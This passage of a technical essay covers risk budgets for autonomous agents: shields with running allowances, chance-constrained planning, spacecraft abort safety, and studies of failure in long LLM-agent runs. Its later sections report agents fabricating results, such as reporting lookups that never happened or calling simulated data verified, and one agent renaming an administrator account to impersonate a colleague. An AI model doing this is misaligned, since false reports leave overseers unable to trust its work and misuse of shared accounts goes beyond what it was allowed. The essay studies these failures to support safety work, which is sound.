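- The allowance in each next state must be at least that state's least risk.

A bad state has a least risk of 1, so any probability of reaching one uses up an equal amount of the allowance. The second rule ensures that the agent always has a way to stay within the allowance from its next state.

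Suppose the database agent is in Clean with an allowance of 1%. A careful step leads to Stuck with probability 0.0001, and Stuck needs an allowance of 1. The most that the agent can have if it returns to Clean is therefore

(0.01 − 0.0001) / 0.9999 = 0.009901.

Each careful step reduces the allowance by about 0.0001. After 90 steps it is 0.00105, and another careful step would reduce it below 0.001, the least risk of Clean, so the shield blocks that step and the agent must stop. The total risk, including the final stop, is 0.995%. The earlier figure of 100 careful steps left no allowance for the stop.

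| Risk limit | Careful steps before the agent must stop | Changes it can push through instead |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 0 |
| 2% | 192 | 0 |
| 5% | 502 | 2 |
| 10% | 1,043 | 5 |

With a 5% limit, the agent has a risk allowance of 1.083% left after pushing through two changes. A half-done change carries a risk of at least 1.099%, so the shield blocks a third change before it begins, and the agent can use the rest of its allowance on 98 careful steps. With a 2% limit, the agent may start a change, but pushing on has a risk of 2.098%, so it may have to undo the change. It could also choose at random, pushing on with a probability of about 90% and otherwise undoing the change, which brings the average risk down to 2%.

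Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove, by induction on the number of steps, that the chance of reaching a bad state never exceeds the allowance, whatever policy the agent follows under the two rules. If the agent is not in a bad state, its chance of reaching one within zero steps is zero. Now suppose that the chance of reaching a bad state within n steps is at most the allowance in every state. The chance within n + 1 steps is the average of the n-step chances from the next states, which is at most the average of the next allowances. The first rule keeps this average at or below the current allowance. The bound therefore holds for any number of steps, and so for a run with no time limit.

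The limit still holds if a supervisor orders the agent to stop at any moment. The agent can then follow the safest policy, whose risk is at most the current allowance. Working until the abort and then switching to the safest policy also follows the two rules, so the total risk stays within the original limit. In this example, the safest policy always ends in either Safe stop or Stuck, so with a 1% limit, an abort at any moment leads to Safe stop with probability at least 0.99.

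This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the theorem covers shields that see only the run so far and the proposed choice. In the model with two rooms, an agent that wants to use the dangerous door in room A gives itself an allowance of 1 there and 0 in room B. An agent with the opposite plan reverses the allowances. The reckless agent would need an allowance of 1 in both rooms, which averages 1, twice the limit. The shield can let through any policy that meets the limit, as long as the agent declares the correct risks. If the least risks are exact, the best policy under the shield earns as much reward as the best policy that meets the limit.

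Goodall and Belardinelli divide the risk in advance, without requiring the agent to declare anything. They give each step a threshold, and the thresholds add up to at most the run's limit. The shield allows an action if the risk of taking it and then switching to the backup policy is below that step's threshold. For the database agent, a careful step followed by a stop has a risk of 0.0011, so a 1% limit allows at most nine careful steps, no matter how the thresholds divide it. The allowance method permits 90 careful steps because it counts the risk of the final stop once instead of at every step.

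### Testing the allowance method

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their shield on six simulated tasks, with risk limits between 0.1% and 5% and episodes of 40 to 1,000 steps. In four of the tasks, an agent moved around a grid, and its moves sometimes went in the wrong direction. Another was a one-ghost version of PAC-MAN whose safety model had more than 100,000 states. They compared the shielded agent with an unshielded one and with two standard methods, constrained policy optimization (CPO) and PPO-Lagrangian, which train an agent to respect a limit but don't enforce it.

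The shielded agent stayed within its limit during training and testing in every task. In the four grid tasks it also earned the maximum reward, or close to it. It learned much more slowly than the unshielded agent in the two tasks where the direct route was next to lava, because it had to find a safer route. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian learned to respect the limits but did not learn to do the tasks well. When Hamel-De le Court and colleagues raised the limit to 50%, CPO found the best policy in two of the simpler tasks, but it took much longer than the shielded agent. The results support the method when the transition probabilities are known and the model is small enough for the recursion.

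The allowance applies to one run, so an agent that gets a new 1% allowance each time has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 runs. Moldovan and Abbeel's rover had a similar problem, since it got a new allowance every time it replanned. An operator can carry the allowance over from one run to the next, but then all the runs must share the 1%.

The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the model's risk probabilities. If each careful step actually had a risk of 0.0002 instead of the modeled 0.0001, the shield would still allow 90 of them, and the total risk would be 1.9% instead of 1%.

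*ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) keeps a running risk allowance without a known model by learning an estimate of the lowest future cost from each state. It guarantees a limit on the average cost of a run, and the limit gets looser as the estimate gets less accurate. For example, if the estimate wrongly put the cost of stopping at zero, an agent would take 100 careful steps before it stopped, and its total risk would be 1.09%.

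## Chance constraints and dividing a risk budget along a plan

A shield checks each action as the agent proposes it, whereas a planner works out a whole course of action in advance and can look for the best one whose total risk stays within the budget. A *chance constraint* allows the plan to break a requirement only with a probability below a stated limit. Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, set out this kind of planning with an industrial example, and engineers now use it for vehicles and spacecraft. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, built a planner that lets a user ask an aircraft to reach a place within 30 minutes with less than a 0.001% chance of failure. They point out that the more common approach, a large penalty for failure, does not guarantee any particular probability of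 failure.

### One limit per step or one for the whole plan

An *individual* constraint limits the chance of breaking one requirement at one step, such as hitting one wall. A *stage-wise* constraint limits the chance of breaking at least one requirement at a given step. Wang and Gros (2022), in *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*, call a constraint *mission-wide* if it limits the chance of breaking any requirement at any point in the plan. Many authors call this a *joint chance constraint*, although some use that name for the stage-wise kind. *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* (1965) already studied limits on joint probabilities.

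A 100-step plan that meets a 1% limit on the chance of failure at each step can still fail far more than 1% of the time, so a guarantee for the whole run needs a joint limit, which caps the chance of any failure during the run. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, explain that per-step limits are popular for infinite runs because, under mild assumptions, the chance of never failing in an infinite run is zero. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) describes joint limits over infinite runs as much less studied, with no exact way to compute the best policy.

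### From a probability to a safety margin

Suppose a drone flies past a wall, and its sideways error follows a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation σ of 10 metres. If the planned path keeps a distance m from the wall, the drone hits the wall with probability 1 − Φ(m/σ), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. To keep this probability at or below δ, the planner needs

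m ≥ σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − δ).

| Allowed chance of hitting the wall | Margin in standard deviations | Margin for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 12.8 m |
| 1% | 2.33 | 23.3 m |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 30.9 m |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 37.2 m |
| 0.001% | 4.26 | 42.6 m |

The planner can now ignore the randomness and keep the planned path m metres from the wall. Charnes and Cooper (1963), in *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, studied when a chance constraint can be replaced by a deterministic one in this way. Below 1% risk, each further tenfold cut in risk adds less than one standard deviation to the margin. This depends on the distribution staying Gaussian far from the average, where engineers have the least data.

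The standard deviation also changes along the route, growing while the drone flies without correcting its course and shrinking when it corrects. In *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (Pilipovsky and Tsiotras, 2020), the planner chooses the corrections together with the route, because stronger corrections use more fuel but allow narrower margins.

### Splitting the limit between checkpoints

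By the union bound, a plan that meets its individual risk limits also meets the joint limit if the individual limits add up to no more than the joint one. The simplest choice is to give every checkpoint the same share of the joint limit. *Risk allocation*, which Ono and Williams introduced in 2008, lets the planner choose the shares as well as the route.

Suppose the drone passes three walls, with a budget of 1% for the whole flight.

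| | Tightest checkpoint | Each of the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Even split: risk | 0.333% | 0.333% |
| Even split: margin | 2.71σ = 27.1 m | 2.71σ = 27.1 m |
| Uneven split: risk | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Uneven split: margin | 2.41σ = 24.1 m | 3.09σ = 30.9 m |

If the tightest checkpoint has room for a margin of only 25 metres, a planner can find an acceptable route with the uneven split but not with the even one. The uneven split reduces the required margin by 3.0 metres at the tightest checkpoint and increases it by 3.8 metres at each of the others. It is worthwhile if a metre at the tightest checkpoint is worth more than about two and a half times as much as a metre at each of the others.

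Pilipovsky and Tsiotras find the best split by *iterative risk allocation*:

1. Start with any valid split, such as an even one, and find the cheapest plan under it.
2. Work out the real risk at each checkpoint. If the path passes 40 metres from a wall, the real risk there is 0.003%, so nearly all of a 0.333% share is unused.
3. Reduce the shares that the plan doesn't fully use. The plan still meets every limit, so its cost stays the same.
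4. Give the freed risk to the checkpoints where the plan keeps exactly the required margin, and find the cheapest plan again. A looser limit can't make the best plan more expensive.

The planner repeats these steps until the cost stops falling. If the cost function is convex (bowl-shaped), the permitted region has no obstacles inside it, and the budget is at most 50%, then choosing the split is a convex problem, so any locally best split is also the best overall. Obstacles make the problem non-convex because passing to the left of a storm and passing to the right are separate options. Ono and colleagues handle obstacles with a branch-and-bound search, which solves the simpler problem for different combinations of these choices and drops any combination that can't beat the best plan found so far.

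### How much the union bound wastes

If the drone's errors at the three walls are independent, the union bound only slightly overestimates the total risk, because the budget is small. If a single faulty compass reading pushes the drone equally far towards all three walls, the real risk is only 0.333%, and a margin of 2.33σ would have been enough to meet the budget.

The waste grows with the number of checks. With 1,000 checkpoints, an even split requires a margin of 4.26σ at each, while an error that persists for the whole flight would still require only 2.33σ. A vehicle that is off course now will probably still be off course a moment later, so checking the same path more often widens the margins even though the flight is no more dangerous.

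A planner also wastes risk budget if it adds up the chances of *being* in a bad state at each step instead of the chances of *entering* one. Because the database agent never leaves Stuck, the planner would count the same failure again at every later step. With a 1% budget it would allow 13 careful steps, although the agent can take 100 before its chance of being stuck reaches 1%.

Schmid and colleagues compared the union-bound method with an exact method in a simulation of a vehicle whose lowest-cost positions lay in a forbidden area. For a 60% chance of staying safe, the union-bound plan had a cost of 5,822, against 4,122 for the exact plan. For a 10% chance, the costs were 4,113 and 1,522. In a model of a fishery that had to keep its stock above a minimum with 75% probability, only the exact method found an acceptable plan. The loss from using the union bound shrinks to zero as the required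 safety approaches certainty, provided certainty is attainable, so it matters less for a 1% risk budget than for a 25% one.

### Planning a way out at every checkpoint

A plan that reaches its goal 99% of the time may still pass through places where an abort would fail. To avoid them, an engineer can attach a backup path to each checkpoint. The planner starts from the predicted spread of positions at each checkpoint, calculates how it would change under the backup policy, and accepts the route only if every backup path reaches a safe state with at least a set probability.

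Each run uses at most one branch, but the branches' risks can still add up. Suppose the main route has a risk of 1% and each of three branches has a risk of 0.5%. If the abort time is fixed in advance, the run fails with probability at most 1.5%. If a supervisor decides during the flight, the bound rises to 2.5%, because the supervisor might tend to choose the branch that is about to fail. A branch's 0.5% is an average over all the positions the drone might have at that checkpoint, whereas the recoverable set R_q requires a return probability of at least q from every state in it.

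Spacecraft are the clearest examples, because their backup policy can be to do nothing. *Successive Convexification for Passively-Safe Spacecraft Rendezvous on Near Rectilinear Halo Orbit* (Elango, Vinod and colleagues, 2025) plans an approach to Gateway, a lunar space station design. The spacecraft starts about 1,000 km away and must reach a point 500 metres from the station within 48 hours. If its engines stop at any moment, even partway through a burn, it must drift for 24 hours without entering a zone around the station. The zone extends 10 km from the station at first, then 1 km, then 200 metres. The plan allows for errors in the starting orbit, the thrusters and the navigation.

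They required only an 80% probability that the drift would be safe. In 1,000 simulated approaches, no run broke this requirement, 0.8% of runs left the cone from which the spacecraft must approach, and 0.4% exceeded the thrusters' limits. The spacecraft took a roundabout path, and the total change in speed from its burns averaged 26.3 metres per second, ranging from 20.2 to 34.8.

Elango and colleagues attribute the absence of failures to their cautious method. Their margin comes from a region that contains 80% of the possible combinations of position and velocity. Because these combinations have six coordinates, the region extends 2.93 standard deviations from the centre. A Gaussian error crosses a single flat boundary at that distance only about 0.17% of the time, so the margin is much stricter than an 80% limit for one boundary, which would need just 0.84 standard deviations. However,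 the constraint applies to each moment separately, so it does not by itself limit the chance that the spacecraft loses its safe drift at some point in the approach.

Drifting for 24 hours gives people a day to regain control, but like hovering in a helicopter, it is also not a fully safe state.

*Chance-Constrained, Drift-Safe Guidance for Spacecraft Rendezvous* (Berning, Burnett and Bieniawski, 2024) analyses a four-burn approach in low Earth orbit and calculates where the spacecraft might drift if it missed a burn. The region within three standard deviations of the predicted path never touched a sphere of 150 metres around the target, so the chance of being inside the sphere at any given moment is below 0.14%. *Abort-safe spacecraft rendezvous under stochastic actuation and navigation uncertainty* (Vinod, Weiss and Di Cairano, 2022) plans the approach so that a safe recovery remains highly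 likely after a partial engine failure.

### When every new plan gets a new budget

Many controllers use *model predictive control*, which means they plan a short stretch, carry out the beginning of the plan, and then plan again with new measurements. If each plan gets its own 1% risk budget, the risks add up, and a mission of 100 independent stretches that each use the full 1% fails 63% of the time, even though every plan meets its limit. Wang and Gros wrote in 2022 that they knew of no model predictive controller for random systems that explicitly and rigorously guaranteed a limit on the risk of the whole mission.

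All the plans must share one budget, as with the shield's allowance. With 100 equal stretches, each gets 0.01%. If each stretch has a single wall, the drone's margin then grows from 23 metres to 37.

A controller cannot reuse the risk allocated to a stretch of the plan just because the system completed that stretch safely. The limit on the probability of failure covers all the runs that might have occurred, including those that failed in that stretch. A good measurement can justify a riskier plan only if the controller has also accounted for the cases in which the measurement would have been bad.

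### Exact planning for a joint limit

*Dynamic programming* finds the policy with the lowest average total cost by working backwards, like the recursion for the return probability. In each state it picks the action with the lowest sum of immediate cost and average future cost. This works because costs add up along a run, but a hard limit on the whole run's risk is not a sum of per-step costs.

Suppose the first step leads with equal probability to a state with no remaining risk or to one with a 2% risk. The plan's total risk is 1%, so it meets a 1% limit. A recursion that applied the limit in each state would reject the plan because the second state exceeds it. Wang and Gros state the condition for the usual recursion to work, which is that penalizing the average risk must give the same result as averaging the penalties. A penalty proportional to the risk satisfies this condition, but a hard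 limit, which is equivalent to no penalty up to 1% and an infinite one above it, does not.

Wang and Gros restore an exact recursion by adding a whole function to the state, which makes the computation much harder. Schmid and colleagues add only a flag that is 1 if the run has already failed and 0 otherwise. The planner adds a penalty λ once, at the end, if the flag is 1. The flag's expected value at the end is the probability of failure, so the expected penalty is λ times that probability and the recursion works. This also answers an argument by Ono and colleagues that limits on expected costs can't bound the probability of failure, because they can when the cost is the flag.

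The planner then searches for the right λ by bisection. It solves the problem for one value, then raises λ if the resulting policy is too risky or lowers it if the policy is safer than necessary, halving the search interval each time.

The database agent shows why that may not be enough. Suppose each completed change earns one point, careful steps earn nothing, and a run lasts up to 1,000 steps. An agent that keeps pushing changes through completes 49 on average before it gets stuck. If the penalty λ is below about 49.05, this is the best policy, and the agent almost certainly ends in Stuck. If λ is higher, the best policy is to stop at once, with a risk of 0.1%. No value of λ leads the search to a policy with a risk near 1%.

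The agent can do better by mixing the two policies. It chooses between them at random before the run, working until it gets stuck with a 0.9% chance of making that choice, and otherwise stopping immediately. The total risk is 1%, and the agent completes 0.44 changes per run on average, the most any policy can achieve within the limit. Schmid and colleagues prove that a random choice between at most two non-random policies is always enough. If cost and safety trade off along a smooth curve with no straight sections, a single policy is enough.

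### Meeting the limit by being reckless now and then

The database agent's solution obeys the 1% limit by doing nothing in about 99 runs out of 100 and wrecking the database in the other. Pushing one change through in 45% of runs and stopping at once in the rest scores just as well, because the planner's score includes the changes that the reckless agent completed before it got stuck.

Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, propose counting only the cost of runs that stay safe. They argue that it doesn't matter how much battery a drone used if it crashed. Under that rule, the reckless mixture scores almost zero, and the mixture with one change still scores 0.44.

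The two objectives were compared on a simulated delivery robot that had to reach a target within 15 steps, while avoiding obstacles, with a probability of 60%. The table gives the average effort spent on movement.

| Course | Usual objective, failed runs | Usual objective, successful runs | Safe runs only, failed runs | Safe runs only, successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.96 | 16.38 | 6.85 | 16.23 |
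| Simple with a slit | 0.68 | 16.23 | 6.75 | 14.31 |
| Zigzag | 0.72 | 13.30 | 6.83 | 12.63 |
| Balls | 0.73 | 9.21 | 4.10 | 7.04 |

Under the usual objective, the failed runs had almost no cost because the robot barely left its starting point. It used the 40% risk allowance to skip deliveries and took long, cautious routes in the other runs. Allowing more risk did not lower the cost of successful deliveries. When the objective counted only safe runs, the robot failed while attempting short cuts, and its successful runs had a lower cost on every course.

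If the new objective excluded only failed runs, the planner could improve its score by crashing any run whose cost was getting high. Schmid and colleagues therefore exclude the highest-cost safe runs too, which removes the reason to crash them. The planner must also track the cost so far, which multiplied the number of states by 225 in their tests.

Counting only safe runs removes the reward for recklessness, but the limit is still an average over runs. An operator can require each policy in the mixture to meet the limit on its own. For the database agent, this rules out changes, since pushing one through and then stopping has a risk of 2.1%. Banning random choices isn't enough, because a policy can use an irrelevant event as a source of randomness, for example by acting recklessly whenever a run starts at a certain second of the clock. Limiting the risk of each action, in addition to the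 joint limit, would stop the agent from pushing changes through, but the agent could still decide at random whether to take careful steps forever.

### After a run has failed

Once the flag records a failure, nothing the agent does can increase the penalty, so the policy only minimises cost. In one of the 2023 simulations, a vehicle had to avoid a forbidden area with 90% probability. If it entered the area, it drove on through under the exact policy but left as fast as possible under the policy based on the union bound. The exact policy had the lower average cost, 7,260 against 7,580. In the fishery, the exact policy was to catch all the remaining fish once the stock had fallen below the minimum.

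This does no harm if the failure is a crash, because nothing is left to protect. Schmid and colleagues say their formulation suits tasks that restart repeatedly from the same state and in which the constraint no longer matters after a violation. Few systems that need to keep a safe state reachable fit that description. An agent that has exposed customers' records, for example, can still lose the database.

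Penalizing every step spent in a forbidden state gives the agent a reason to leave, but it can also make the planner choose a policy that is more likely to fail. For example, in a three-step run with a penalty of 1 per forbidden step, a policy with a 10% chance of entering a forbidden state at the first step and staying there has an expected penalty of 0.3. A policy with a 20% chance of entering one at the last step has an expected penalty of 0.2, so the planner prefers it even though it is twice as likely to fail. The fishery policy under such penalties also called for crashing the stock near the end, when few steps were left to penalize.

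A better remedy is to set a separate limit on the chance of losing the way back. An operator might allow a 10% chance of leaving the permitted region and a 1% chance of ever reaching a state like Stuck, and track each with its own flag. The recursion still works because the average of each flag is a probability, but the planner must now find two penalties. The 1% limit still constrains the agent after a breach. But it applies to the average over all runs, so if 10% of runs breach the region, the agent could lose the way back in one in ten of those and still comply. An operator who wants a reliable abort after a breach must require a minimum return probability from every state the agent can reach after the breach.

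## How failure builds up in long runs of AI agents

Shields and chance-constrained planners both need the probability that a step makes safe states unreachable. The large studies of language-model agents instead measure how often agents fail their tasks. An agent that stops cleanly halfway through has failed its task but can still return to a safe state, while one that deletes the backups as it finishes the job has succeeded but can no longer return. A task success rate therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the risk that counts against the risk budget.

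*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. The agent renamed the administrator account it was using "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The task failed completely, but an administrator could presumably have changed the name back. Restoring the agent's own state would not have reversed the change, because the account belonged to a shared system.

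### How long a task agents can complete

The usual measure of long runs is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a fitted curve predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, put the best public models at up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

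The 27 hours measure task difficulty, not how long the agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. One cannot convert the figure into a number of steps, so it doesn't give a value for the horizon N either.

The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in them as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but would barely change how fast they double. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

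A guarantee of recoverability usually needs a probability far above 50%. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would depend heavily on the method. Anyone who wants such a figure has to assume how the risk of failure changes with task length.

### A constant hazard or a falling one

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest assumption, that an agent has a constant hazard (rate of failure) for each minute a human would need to do the task. The 50% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, is then a half-life, so an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of two-hour ones. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data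 at the time, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. His explanation was that a long task is a chain of subtasks and that agents are not very good at recovering after failing one.

By February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, had given up the constant hazard. A reanalysis of METR's data had replaced it with a *Weibull* curve, in which an agent completes a task of length t with probability

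exp(−(t/s)^k).

The parameter s sets the scale, and k sets how the hazard changes as the task goes on. The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The fitted k was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people.

The choice of curve matters most for short tasks. With a 50% horizon of 27 hours, a constant hazard gives a 99% horizon of 23 minutes, while a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 gives 84 seconds. The log-logistic curve METR uses fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer. Ord concluded that horizons at 99% reliability are "deeply uncertain".

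### Why the curve cannot show what happens within a task

All these curves compare different tasks, and long tasks differ from short ones in more than length. Ord warned in a 2025 footnote that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could look like a falling hazard. Suppose the agent has a constant 10% chance of failing per hour of human work on half of all tasks, and a constant 50% chance on the other half. Its success rate is then 70% on one-hour tasks, 53% on two-hour tasks, 43% on three-hour tasks and 36% on four-hour tasks. If these numbers described the course of a single task, the risk would fall from 30% in the first hour to 24%, 19% and 16% in the next three. But the hazard is constant within each task, and the risk only seems to fall because the long tasks that the agent completes are mostly the easy ones.

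In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proved a general version of this result for a model in which each task has its own difficulty, which multiplies the hazard and does not depend on the task's length. In that model, the k of a fitted Weibull curve is only a lower limit on the k within each task. A fitted k of 0.6 rules out within-task hazards that fall more steeply than that, but hazards that fall less steeply, stay constant or rise could all produce exactly the same curve, given a suitable mixture of difficulties. More data of the same kind would not distinguish between them.

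### What repeated runs add

Zhao then showed that running each task more than once supplies the missing information. Let Z be the difficulty of a task, so that the agent succeeds with probability exp(−Z(t/s)^k). If two runs of the task are independent, both succeed with the square of this probability, which is

exp(−2Z(t/s)^k) = exp(−Z(2^(1/k) t/s)^k).

The right-hand side is the chance that a single run succeeds on an equally difficult task that is 2^(1/k) times as long. This factor doesn't depend on Z, so averaging over all the tasks doesn't change it. One can therefore plot how often one run succeeds and how often two runs both succeed against task length, and read k from the horizontal distance between the curves. The factor is 2 with a constant hazard (k = 1), 4 if k = 0.5, and 1.41 if k = 2.

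Zhao applied this to METR's published runs and estimated 1/k, which is 1 for a constant hazard and smaller for a rising one. In the main analyses, no model had a 95% interval entirely above 1, so they gave no evidence of a hazard that falls within tasks. In the older of METR's two data releases, the intervals for all five of the strongest models lay entirely below 1. For GPT-5, the estimate was 0.30 (interval 0.12 to 0.54), so two runs on tasks of a given length both succeeded about as often as one run on tasks only 1.23 times as long.

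Those intervals use only pairs of runs from different batches, because a fault in shared equipment could make runs launched together succeed or fail together, which would look like a rising hazard. In the newer release, only five strong models had enough such pairs, and three of the five intervals lay below 1. With all pairs of runs, nine of ten intervals lay below 1. When Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten did.

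The result depends on assumptions that Zhao says the data cannot verify:

- Given the task, separate runs are independent.
- The mixture of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.
- METR's log-logistic curve describes how success falls with length.
- A task that takes a person two hours behaves like the first two hours of a longer task.

Without the last assumption, a k above 1 could mean that risk rises during a run, or that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) gives some reason to suspect the second. Its analysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems found that difficulty for AI barely changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and 30 minutes, but increases steadily with human time beyond that. To settle the question, someone would have to run the same task at several lengths.

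Failures clearly cluster by task. METR reports that on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, two runs of a randomly chosen task both succeed with probability 0.42, compared with 0.25 if the runs were independent. A second attempt at a failed task is therefore less likely to succeed than the average success rate suggests.

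Short tests can't certify that long runs will stay within a risk budget when we don't know how the hazard changes over a run. Suppose tests show that 1% of runs lose their path to a safe state in the first 100 steps. If the risk follows a Weibull curve, the share lost by 1,000 steps is 3.9% with a falling hazard (k = 0.6), 9.6% with a constant hazard (k = 1) and 63% with a rising hazard (k = 2).

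### Do errors compound faster than independent ones would?

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, ran 23,392 episodes with ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. With a standard agent program, average success was 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes, 59.8% on tasks of up to half an hour, 50.5% on tasks of up to two hours and 52.1% on longer ones.

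The decline depended on the kind of work. A score that gives credit for partly finished tasks fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes can need as few as four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for software tasks that take people the same time. The number of actions may therefore measure an agent's exposure to error better than the time a person would need.

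Khanal and colleagues argue that success rates fall faster with task length than they would if each step failed independently. Their main example is Qwen3 30B, which completed 75.8% of the short tasks. Counting a long task as four short ones, they predicted 0.758⁴, or 33%, and observed 22%. However, eight of the ten models did better on the long tasks than this rule predicts. DeepSeek V3, for example, reached 84.8%, where the rule gives 74.5%. The factor of four is also a guess. Measured by how long they take a human, the long tasks are at least six times as long as the short ones, and a factor of six would predict 19% for Qwen3 30B, less than the 22% observed.

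A better sign of clustering is that many failed runs went wrong near the start. The share of GLM-4.5 Air runs that ended before completing even the first subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on the longest, and for DeepSeek V3 from 2% to 11%. Khanal and colleagues conclude that an agent which makes a wrong assumption tends to keep it. In their appendix, they attribute the extra failures to correlation between errors as such, but for a given average risk per step, correlated errors make an error-free run more likely, because errors that coincide fall in fewer runs. Correlation does harm here because an early error persists and spoils later steps.

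Some of the failures may have had other causes. The test program cut off runs that used too many tokens (the units of text a model processes) or repeated the same call three times within six steps, and longer tasks are more likely to hit such limits. Each of the 23,392 episodes also worked on its own copy of the files, so the study measured how often agents failed tasks but gave them almost no chance to destroy something that nobody could restore.

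### Where errors enter a run

Wang and colleagues studied how errors persist in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. For each run, the language model Claude followed a written protocol to find the earliest fault that led to the failure, trace how it spread and judge which safeguards could have caught it. No human checked the annotations, but the earliest fault Claude identified was within one step of the decisive mistake in 59% of the 88 runs where a human had labeled that mistake.

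The typical error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median delay before it showed in the outcome was 67% of the run's length. Of the 95 errors, 40 were wrong decisions made with adequate information, and 25 were fabrications, such as reporting a lookup that never took place. In 68 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 19 others, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

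Noticing a problem rarely helped. An agent or a tool flagged something wrong in 29 runs, and 34 runs included some response, usually a new plan or another attempt. No response removed the error completely, and four removed part of it. The new plans typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same loop returned in another form.

| Safeguard | Runs in which it would have reached the error |
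|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 74% |
| Fixed statement of the task and its limits | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the environment | 43% |
| Rule for stopping stalled runs | 40% |
| Recording the source of every stored fact | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |

These percentages are judgements about what a safeguard would have detected, since Wang and colleagues did not rerun the agents with the safeguards in place. They also judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it.

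None of the 95 runs changed an outside system in a way that mattered, so the study can't show how often errors become permanent. It also covers only failed runs, leaving out those in which an agent repaired an error and finished the job, so it can't show how often repairs succeed in general.

### A model with recovery

A small model with illustrative numbers shows how much the speed of repair matters. An agent is either *working* or *in error*. At each working step, it makes an error with probability 0.01. At each step in error, the error becomes permanent with probability 0.001, which leaves the agent without a way back, as in Stuck. With probability r, the agent instead repairs the error and goes back to work.

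| Chance of repair per step, r | Share of errors that become permanent | Runs that lose the way back in 1,000 steps | In 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 1.9% | 18% |
| 0.05 | 2.0% | 15% | 81% |
| 0 | 100% | 59% | nearly 100% |

The third column counts only cases where the agent can no longer return to a safe state. With a 1% chance of error at each step, almost every 1,000-step run contains at least one error, since the chance of having none is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. If every error ruined the task, the agent would almost never succeed, but with quick repair it would keep a way back to a safe state in 98% of runs.

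The risk per step is roughly 0.001 times the share of time the agent spends in error. That share is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.5), or about 2%, with quick repair (r = 0.5) and about 17% with slow repair (r = 0.05). The agent can therefore run for 515 steps with quick repair, but only 77 with slow repair, before its total risk exceeds 1%.

For the agent with slow repair, halving the chance of making an error would cut the loss over 1,000 steps from 15% to 8.4%, and halving the chance that an error becomes permanent would cut it to 7.8%. Repairing errors ten times as fast would cut it to 1.9%.

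Quick repair also makes an abort more reliable. Suppose the agent must repair its error before it can stop safely, and has ten steps to complete the abort. The return probability from a state of error is then 99.7% with r = 0.5, but only 40% with r = 0.05. With slow repair, if a supervisor orders an abort at a random moment late in a run, there is about a one in six chance that the agent is in a state of error. The chance is higher if the supervisor orders the abort because something looks wrong.

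### What detection and undo cannot change

To repair an error, an agent must notice it and remove it. If it notices an error with probability 0.5 per step but its response removes the cause only one time in ten, the repair probability r is 0.05 per step, and 15% of runs reach a point where they can no longer return to a safe state, despite the good detector. The responses Wang and colleagues recorded would correspond to an r close to zero, though only for runs that failed. An early error can also predate the agent's checkpoints, and then restoring the latest one restores the error too.

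An undo that sometimes does damage can do more harm than good. Suppose the agent attempts a repair with probability 0.5 at each step it spends in error, and 1% of the attempts leave no way back to a safe state, as "undo" does in the four-state example. The loss over 1,000 steps rises from 1.9% to 11%, because the agent makes about ten errors per run and each one now requires a risky repair. That is still much better than never repairing, and slightly better than repairing slowly without risk.

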